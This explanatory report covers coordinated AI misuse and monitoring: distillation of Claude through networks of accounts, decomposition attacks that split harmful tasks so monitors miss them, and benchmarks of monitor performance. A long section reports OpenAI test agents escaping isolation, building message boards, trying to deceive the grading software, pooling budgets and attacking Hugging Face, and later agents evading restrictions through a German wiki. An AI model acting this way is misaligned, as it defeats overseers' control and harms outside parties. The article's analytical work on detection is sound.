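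Payments and IP addresses may show that the accounts belong to one proxy service, but not which of its customers is distilling Claude. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not assume that one customer was behind all the accounts in a network. Banning the whole network would also cut off customers who were not distilling Claude, although they were using an unauthorised reseller.

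Some proxy services also use stolen credentials. Banning an account accessed this way punishes the legitimate company or person who owns it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, but they are less likely to keep sending it the same narrow set of tasks.

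### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic's February statement gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of legitimate users affected. The 24,000 accounts are only those Anthropic found, and the total could be much higher. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in tracing each campaign to a company, but did not publish the records outsiders would need to check this.

Anthropic released some figures in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences reduced the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to 许's Chinese-language news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. The report also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for software that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning that Claude writes before an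 answer.

This rate measures errors by the software that blocks requests, not how often Anthropic wrongly links accounts. Many of the blocked requests could also be false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt and the software caught them all, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that only one blocked request in eleven would be a real attempt. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so customers also pay for those blocked by mistake.

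Anthropic can measure only the distillation it knows about, so the reduction of 90% to 99% is not a detection rate either. A campaign it never noticed would be missing from the figures both before and after the change.

Some of the new defences work without identifying the distiller. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Summaries therefore make distillation less effective even through accounts that Anthropic has not found, though by this measure most of the benefit remains.

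### Earlier research on colluding accounts

Researchers call copying a model through its answers "model extraction", and they considered attacks by groups of accounts long before 2026. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model users have learned. In one test with ten attackers, a single attacker learned 28% of the model after 1,000 queries. Three attackers who pooled their answers learned 51%, and five learned 69%.

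A provider could check every group of five among ten users, because there are only 252. But 24,000 accounts form more than 10<sup>19</sup> such groups, so the provider has to find likely groups first. *DAWN* (2019) proposes marking a model's answers so that its owner can recognise a copy of the model. It assumes that at most a few tens of real customers collude, and suggests that providers could link fake accounts by their IP addresses and query patterns.

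*FDINet* (2023) compares customers two at a time to test whether their queries seem to come from the same attack. This is more practical than checking larger groups, but 100,000 accounts still form 5 billion pairs. A test that wrongly linked one innocent pair in a million would create 5,000 false links.

Most other detectors were not designed to find groups. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reviews extraction detectors that keep a record of past queries and finds that none combined queries from different users, which left them all open to Sybil attacks. It also warns that combining queries could leak information about one customer's queries to another.

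Another approach is to make the answers less useful when someone pools them. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, which are models that turn data into lists of numbers. It transforms the numbers differently for each account, so an attacker with many accounts has to work out how to convert all the lists to a common form. This is harder with a chatbot, because its customers need readable text. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences that alter or restrict a language model's output and found that most gave little protection.

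### Finding a group from its requests

If payments and IP addresses do not link the accounts, the provider can still look for groups that ask unusual questions. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this with real chatbot conversations. The monitor works as follows:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's requests.
2. It compares the summary with ordinary traffic from recent weeks.
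3. It looks for a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same way.
4. It raises an alert if the group stands out more than the most distinctive groups of ordinary users did in past weeks.

Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user. The table shows how often the most robust version of the monitor detected them in 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design it.

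| Activity | Weeks with an alert |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.9% |
| Distillation with prompts from a mathematics data set | 100% |
| The same, with half the prompts replaced by ordinary ones | 57% |
| A campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 4% |
| A customer testing the model on mathematics from ten accounts | 100% |

In earlier tests, monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. But the group monitor was just as certain to flag the customer's innocent test as it was to flag a real campaign, because it detects an unusual concentration of topics, whatever the cause.

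Hiding the campaign made distillation less effective. A small model gained 10.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training on 3,000 exchanges from the openly mathematical campaign, but only 2.2 points after training on exchanges from the campaign that was hardest to detect. This test used one small model and one subject, so the effect may be different for a large company.

Khilar's simulated campaigns also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts the monitor examined, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. The method may also fail completely against a company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Moonshot did, because those requests come from ordinary users.

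Query monitoring is more useful when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of the accounts in a simulated campaign, Khilar's method found at least 96% of all the accounts in the campaign, although it also had to be given the campaign's size.

### Finding a group from its timing

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) also starts from known accounts, but uses only data on when requests arrive and answers finish. Suppose a program has eight workers that share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request, perhaps from a different account. Then at most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one becomes idle, another soon becomes busy.

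Khilar measures this turn-taking with the ratio

*R* = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of the variances of the individual accounts).

Variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates. An account that is busy 20% of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If 40 people use the accounts independently, the number of busy accounts averages eight but often rises or falls by two or three. The variance of that number is also 6.4, so *R* is 1. If eight workers who are always busy use the accounts instead, the number stays at exactly eight, so its variance and *R* are both 0. Pauses between requests would raise *R* somewhat.

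In tests with up to about 3,000 real accounts, Khilar gave the method 20% of the accounts in a simulated pool. For several kinds of pool, it needed at most 20 minutes of traffic to rank the pool's remaining accounts above unrelated ones at least 92% of the time. But some ways of dividing requests among accounts leave no such pattern, and on the same traffic, a search of all accounts failed to find pools with no known members.

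The provider can also delay the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and check whether requests from another account then arrive late. If they do, the same software probably controls both accounts. Shared habits cannot explain the late requests, because the provider chose the answers at random.

A legitimate company that spreads its work over ten accounts would produce the same results. Khilar says timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

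### Sharing indicators between AI companies

Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, companies that had seen the same actors on their own services helped confirm who was responsible. Sharing can also reveal campaigns that no single provider sees in full. For example, Zhipu had another US company's model solve cybersecurity problems and used Claude mainly to grade the answers.

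Sharing indicators is less intrusive than pooling payment data, as banks have tried, but indicators can be misleading. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. If Anthropic shared those IP addresses, another company that blocked them might also block the households that normally use them. Anthropic also asks the users of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, which helps only if the proof is hard to fake.

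NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) recommends much broader sharing, with AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers comparing activity across their services. It also advises companies to watch for accounts whose usage is high for their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. These checks might have caught accounts like Alibaba's, with 860 exchanges a day, but probably not accounts with six a day.

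The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would make false alarms harder to correct, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing it and would have no reason to complain.

### How much distillation explains

The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says the Chinese government probably knew. Some of its details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

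Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that the technique is standard, but this defense does not address the accusations about false identities and stolen credentials. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

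The number of exchanges roughly measures how much data a company collected, but not how much the data improved its models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the data, and only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models.

Anthropic is the main source for the allegations, and it has an interest in them. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February account to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found separate evidence that Chinese organisations train models on American models' output, but its review does not confirm Anthropic's count of accounts. Anthropic also had a financial reason to overlook distillation,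 since the distillers were paying customers, and it says turning them away cost it meaningful revenue. Its counts of exchanges, which come from its own records, are therefore more credible than its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

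## Monitors for harmful work split into harmless-looking requests

AI companies also limit how harmful a single request may be. A model trained for safety refuses to help with a cyberattack. A second system that reads the conversation, here called a monitor, can block what the model lets through. If the model and the monitor both judge one request at a time, someone can split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

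Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting a harmful request helps an attacker. They collected 50 dangerous multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-protected models usually refused. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions that a weak model derived from them. With those answers, the weak model got about half the original questions right.

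### An espionage campaign and hackers' chat logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the GTG-1002 campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Copies of Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The operators split the work into harmless-looking tasks and misled Claude about what the work was for.

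The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic did not say how many accounts the group used or how long the campaign had run unnoticed, so we can't tell how much activity it took to trigger the monitors.

In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro you've got this*, based on chat logs that hackers had left exposed. It lists splitting risky work over several sessions and files as an effective way past safeguards, though many hackers succeeded just by giving a false explanation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the operators of one toolkit used more than a dozen agents with different roles, none of which had the full objective. The logs come from hackers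 who made mistakes, so they do not show how common splitting is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, which run on the provider's systems, so the providers could have monitored the requests.

In one of the logs, a model wrote a basic version of an attack tool before objecting to it. A monitor that raised an alarm at that point would also have been too late.

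### What a monitor with memory can see

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the input it receives, when it gives a score and how it calculates the score. A monitor without state scores only the latest message, while one with state also uses earlier messages, or a summary of them, so it can give the same message a higher score because of what came before. Both raise an alarm when a score reaches a threshold.

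For example, Brown and colleagues mention fraudsters who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. Suppose that a monitor gives scores from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm at 7:

| Request | Score on its own | Score with history |
|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter for Anna, an accountant | 1 | 1 |
| Write one for Boris, an engineer with the same phone number | 1 | 3 |
| Answer a question in Anna's job interview | 1 | 4 |
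| Answer a question in Boris's interview, in the same voice | 1 | 7 |

Each request adds evidence by making some innocent explanations of the earlier ones less likely. The evidence does not rule out every innocent explanation, since a careers adviser helping a couple prepare could make much the same requests.

Giving a monitor memory also makes it more expensive to run. If a conversation has 70 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 2,485 messages, compared with 70 if it reads each message once. Using a summary of earlier messages is cheaper, but the summary may leave out a detail that becomes important later.

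### Tests on single conversations

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues developed monitors of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A sequential monitor rereads the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and estimates whether together they serve a harmful goal. According to Pramod and colleagues, these monitors worked well even with cheap models, although mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful task harder to recognise. In the test, an alarm counted as correct at any point up to the step at which the harmful goal became achievable.

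In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built on these tasks, using a language model to turn the requests into about 6,200 full transcripts in which an agent works with simulated tools. In 582 transcripts, the agent completes a harmful task that the user has split into three to thirteen requests. Another 583 are harmless counterparts, and 582 mix harmless requests into the harmful ones. The agent refuses in 1,644. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection, where an outsider's instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email.

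The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them on the split tasks, all using the same mid-sized model. AUC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful transcripts above harmless ones, and random guessing gives 50%. The last two columns show results when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm at the right time |
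|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 90% | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, judging the purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's latest action | 95% | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 95% | 93% | 50% |

Giving the monitor memory reduced the share of attacks it missed from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The monitor without memory still did fairly well, probably because in many transcripts the agent does something plainly harmful several requests before the end. That monitor would have less evidence if every step looked harmless.

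The second monitor had the highest AUC on split tasks but scored only 52% on prompt injection, which is close to chance. The third scored 98.5% on prompt injection, so it would be the safer choice for a platform that faces both threats.

### Alarms at the wrong time

Pramod and colleagues call the right time for an alarm the "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript of a phishing scheme, the window opens about a third of the way through, when the agent decides to send fraudulent emails, and closes near the end, when it sends off the stolen data.

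The best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the test data. When they fixed thresholds in advance, the share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. An early alarm can still stop an attack, but it may be based on preparation that innocent users also do. The second monitor in the table often reacted to the user's request, just one message before the window opened, and after an adjustment for this it did about as well as the third. I therefore think its 17% reflects the strictness of the measure as much as poor judgement.

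With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions also wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent declined the first harmful step.

### A 10% false-positive rate in practice

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are split attacks. A monitor with the third row's results would flag 94 of the attacks and about 100,000 innocent conversations, so roughly one alert in 1,065 would be correct. If each review took five minutes, the service would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Automatically blocking flagged conversations would avoid that expense, but an innocent customer with 20 conversations a month would have about two of them blocked.

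For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, a thousandth of the cap. The benchmark is too small to show whether any monitor achieves this. It includes about 525 harmless transcripts for testing split-task monitors, and a monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of almost 0.6%. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

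The 10% cap is still useful for comparing monitors. It could also suit a low-compute first stage that chooses conversations for a slower, more accurate monitor, as long as that monitor removed nearly all the false alarms.

### Work spread over several sessions

Each transcript in the Oxford benchmark is one continuous conversation with one agent, whereas GTG-1002 and some of the hackers in the Talos logs worked across many sessions. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a coordinator gives each request to a different agent, a monitor that watches each agent separately does no better than one that judges each message on its own. An operator that runs all the agents can watch the coordinator, whose record contains every request.

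*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on 26 attacks spread over several sessions and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. In a second version of the attacks, a language model reworded suspicious sessions so that each looked innocent on its own.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, attack-like cases |
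|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in full | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages from all sessions | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row is unsurprising, because the rewording was aimed at that monitor. The monitor in the second row missed half of the reworded attacks, even though it had all the evidence and the logs fitted comfortably within what it could read at once. Selecting a few messages worked better, apparently because it left fewer harmless messages around the important ones. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026 by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Showing monitors more history did not help, but a monitor that kept track of suspicious developments caught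 the agent.

Azarafrooz's test is small. Three false alarms in 14 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 51%.

### Work spread over accounts and providers

A provider knows which sessions belong to the same account. For attacks that use several accounts, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes grouping similar requests from all users as they arrive and having a second monitor judge each group. But as with distillation, the requests in a group may come from one attacker or from many unrelated customers.

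Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated what this uncertainty costs. Suppose an attacker needs three pieces of code, and 40, 25 and 10 innocent users ask for the same pieces. The monitor recognises each piece perfectly but cannot tell which request is the attacker's. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to block everyone who asks for the third piece, including ten innocent users. If the provider will accept only one wrongly blocked user per attack on average, it can do this one time in ten, and the other nine attacks succeed. In general,

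lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*,

where *B* is the number of innocent requests the provider is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The rate is zero if *B* is larger than *D*.

Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Stopping every attack would require blocking 1,998 of the innocent requests, or 17.5%. If at most 1% of innocent requests can be blocked, the formula gives attacks a 94% success rate even against an ideal monitor. About 98% of attacks succeeded against the best practical monitor that stayed within the researchers' limits, an adaptation of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' method. An adaptation of the grouping method stayed within the limits only by blocking almost nothing.

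The result holds only if the provider cannot link the attacker's accounts. Monitoring works better if innocent users have established accounts and attackers have new ones. In the most favourable case, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while blocking only 0.8% of innocent requests. But this advantage shrank when attackers could try again after a block. With similar limits on false alarms, 37% of attacks succeeded within two attempts and 92% within sixteen. Providers would therefore need to link accounts, as Anthropic did with the distillers, or make it harder to open new accounts and try repeatedly.

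The 17.5% block rate also applies only to innocent requests for the same pieces. If these make up one in 1,000 innocent requests, the provider would block about 0.02% of all innocent requests. That might be acceptable for specialised knowledge about biological weapons, which few people need, but not for common programming tasks.

No provider can monitor the whole task if part of it happens elsewhere. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's own model combined the answers, so GPT-5's provider would not have seen the result. Cisco Talos found a hacker who abandoned a model with safeguards and finished the work with one that had none.

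### Tracking where files come from

Agents also pass work to each other through files. One agent may save a customer list to a folder on Monday to check some bills, and on Thursday another may be asked to email everything in that folder to a supplier. A monitor that processes only Thursday's session cannot determine what the list was for.

*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tagging each file or other artefact, such as a log, when an agent writes it. The tag records the session, the request that led to the file and the agent's role. When another agent reads the file, the monitor also receives the tag, so it can raise an alarm if an action combines files from requests with incompatible purposes.

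Collecting the requests from every session may not be enough to detect a split attack. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, detected 60% of attacks that took place in one continuous conversation. It detected only 26% of attacks split over sessions when it was given all their requests mixed with unrelated ones. The comparison is rough because these were different kinds of attack. A tag would identify which sessions had contributed to a file, so the monitor would not have to infer this from the topics.

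Lin and colleagues did not build the system and left its storage costs and false-positive rate to future work. False alarms could be frequent because people often reuse files for new purposes. For example, the supplier might have a good reason to receive the customer list.

The tags would also have to carry over when an agent summarises or converts a file. Azarafrooz describes how a secret can lose its connection to its source when one session summarises it and a later session sends out the summary. Even complete tags would cover only storage the operator controls, and would be lost if someone copied the text into another company's service.

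## OpenAI's isolated test agents that worked together in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing began working together without being asked. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the distillation and hacking campaigns, by contrast, people chose to split up the work.

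Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the agents found each other

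The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, starting on July 7. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had a limited reasoning budget, which in some cases lasted for days. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could all install software packages from the same internal server.

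OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. On July 8 some of them noticed traces of other agents on the package server and began leaving messages there. The main message board started that evening, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on it in the first three hours. By July 13 the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that the models had never solved.

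The agents soon worked out the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to read their records and reject answers obtained this way, so they started several joint projects to deceive it. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

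When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified joining by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Passing on work and using leftover budgets

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent appeared on it with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the new agent its notes and unfinished projects, reasoning that the new agent could "take over research".

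The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. These agents had little to lose, and the others could learn from the results. One agent pressed another to go ahead because the information would "save hundreds". On July 9 an agent volunteered for an experiment that could end its run and then stopped responding. Other agents soon warned the whole board not to repeat the experiment.

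A hypothetical example shows how this gets around a budget. Suppose a developer wants to know what one agent can do in 100 hours and gives each agent that much time. The first agent spends 95 hours on a project and passes its notes to a second, which spends another 90. Ten more agents each use their last five hours on experiments for the same project. The project has now taken 235 hours of work, although no agent has used more than 100.

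A cap on the group's total hours would not have prevented this, because the twelve agents were entitled to 1,200 hours between them. The developer had approved that total but had not approved concentrating the hours on one project. To notice the problem, the developer would have to add up the hours by project.

METR could not determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It believes they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it cannot study what the scoring software does next, but other agents can. However, the group had not found a general way to deceive the scoring software by July 13.

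### Which limits the agents evaded

| Limit | What the agents did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from other runs | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files | Strong. METR had the messages and traced 93 of a random 100 to the exact action that produced them |
| No internet access | Agents reached outside websites and services | Strong. OpenAI and Hugging Face both found traces |
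| Working only on the assigned target | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Strong, although the number comes from an AI classifier |
| A budget for each run | Agents passed on work and used each other's leftover budgets | Partial. There is no evidence that any run overspent, and OpenAI withheld the sizes of the budgets |

Isolation was the most important limit, because once the agents could communicate, each could use what the others had learned about getting around the remaining limits. The agents also ran programs on a computer that someone else was renting from the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI's budgets did not cover that computer.

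### Warning signs from May to July

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Most came from systems that many agents shared.

| Date | Signal | Where it appeared | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left notes for each other and gained internet access | Individual agents' records and the package server | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
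| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual activity on the research network | Shared infrastructure | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4 | The package server failed under the agents' traffic | Shared infrastructure | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the server's access roles | Shared infrastructure | Staff began stopping the test the same day |

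The first note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent's record would show that it had written the note, but not whether another agent answered. A single note could also be harmless. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began with an agent saving a file as a reminder to itself.

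In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what these observations meant for containing its agents.

According to OpenAI, the June 27 alert led staff to correctly trace the network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why, but ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like a normal part of the test.

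A week later, the server failed. The traffic came from many agents, so a check on each agent's requests might have found nothing unusual. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken control of the server, and treated this as a security breach. They removed the shared password and closed the gaps they knew about. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but the leaders of the response did not realise the board was important.

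Erasing the old messages did not remove what the model had learned, and agents were leaving messages on the new server within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier board existed. It later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased sharply during one training run.

The July 19 alert came nearly eleven days after the first message on the new server and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

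On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. OpenAI had recovered stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence, as each bank does when payments cross several banks.

### What individual records and the shared server could show

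The later alerts came from shared systems, but the agents' own records also contained clear evidence. In their reasoning, agents did little to hide the message board, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!"

At the time, OpenAI had software that monitored agents by reading their reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding agents, not research tests. OpenAI says the version it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the first breach of Hugging Face and at least nine days before the actual alert. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on one that looks different. The method also depends on agents writing down what they are doing.

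One agent's record could show contact with others, but only the server showed the group's size. Ordinary activity on the server would have caused few false alarms. METR examined the part of the server that held the main board and estimated that less than 5% of the entries other than messages came from normal use. A monitor that compared the server's activity with normal package installation would probably have raised an alarm without having to identify the agents involved.

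Identifying the agents is harder. Many of the runs in May and June used the same password, so the server's log may not have distinguished them. METR had to match messages to the records of about 1,300 agents. This is a reason to record which agent reads and writes each shared file, as a graph of agents' activity would require.

OpenAI could not rely on the agents to report each other. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that they had nobody to tell, but they did not look for a way to report the problem. Instead of alerting a human, one agent that found an exposed secret asked others on the message board to deal with it.

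OpenAI's technical report does not say how many other security alerts its staff received in these months. Without this number, we cannot calculate the alerts' precision or tell how easy it would have been to pick out the important ones. The four signals look more obvious together than they would have among hundreds of unrelated alerts.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident therefore shows what agents can do together, but not how often customers' agents would do it.

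METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A smaller budget for each run might have reduced the problem, even though agents could pool their budgets once they joined.

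The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13. Almost all the agent records they read were from July 7 or later. They did not investigate the earlier training incidents, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although METR says it left out nothing else important to the conclusions.

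The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out deliberate deception. The agents under study had also made small alterations to about 7% of the records.

METR had the messages themselves and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so the main facts do not depend only on this analysis. The agents' motives are less certain. For example, METR did not have time to carefully check how its software had classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack.

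OpenAI decided how to train the agents, what they shared and whether to keep the tests running, although nobody told the agents to cooperate. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) therefore object to calling the agents "rogue". They warn that the term could help OpenAI defend itself in investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. The June 27 decision supports their point, since people already knew about the message board and chose to continue.

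### Agents on a German wiki and a web scanner

In September, outside researchers found signs of similar activity on public websites. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer questions by looking up information online, and were supposed to have read-only access to websites. They used an old German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

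This wiki had received only about 20 edits in a decade before agents first wrote on it on May 24. They edited it on 26 of the next 30 days, and an administrator was already deleting their pages by June 19. Counting edits would have revealed the activity with almost no risk of a false alarm, but OpenAI would have had to monitor a website it did not own.

Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on June 21, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had discovered the activity and probably intervened. If so, some OpenAI staff knew about one group of cooperating agents before the June 27 alert about another. The researchers think the two groups were separate because they had different tasks and used different message boards.

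OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it was "past time" to set standards for when and how it discloses such incidents, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had apparently used it to reach information they could not get directly. The researchers found good evidence of this from March 6 and weaker evidence from November 2025. The most recent activity was on September 16, 2026.

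The agents also tried three times to break into providers of public data, including an Australian government health website, while working on ordinary research questions. Cable and colleagues found no sign that these attempts succeeded. They linked two of the attempts to the wiki group because the targets, methods and timing matched. The rest of the traffic is weaker evidence of cooperation, since agents with the same training could have discovered the service separately.

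Both findings suggest that the July incident was not a one-off accident. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. But public websites reveal only the agents that leave visible traces there, so we cannot use these sites to estimate how common such cooperation is.

### OpenAI's changes

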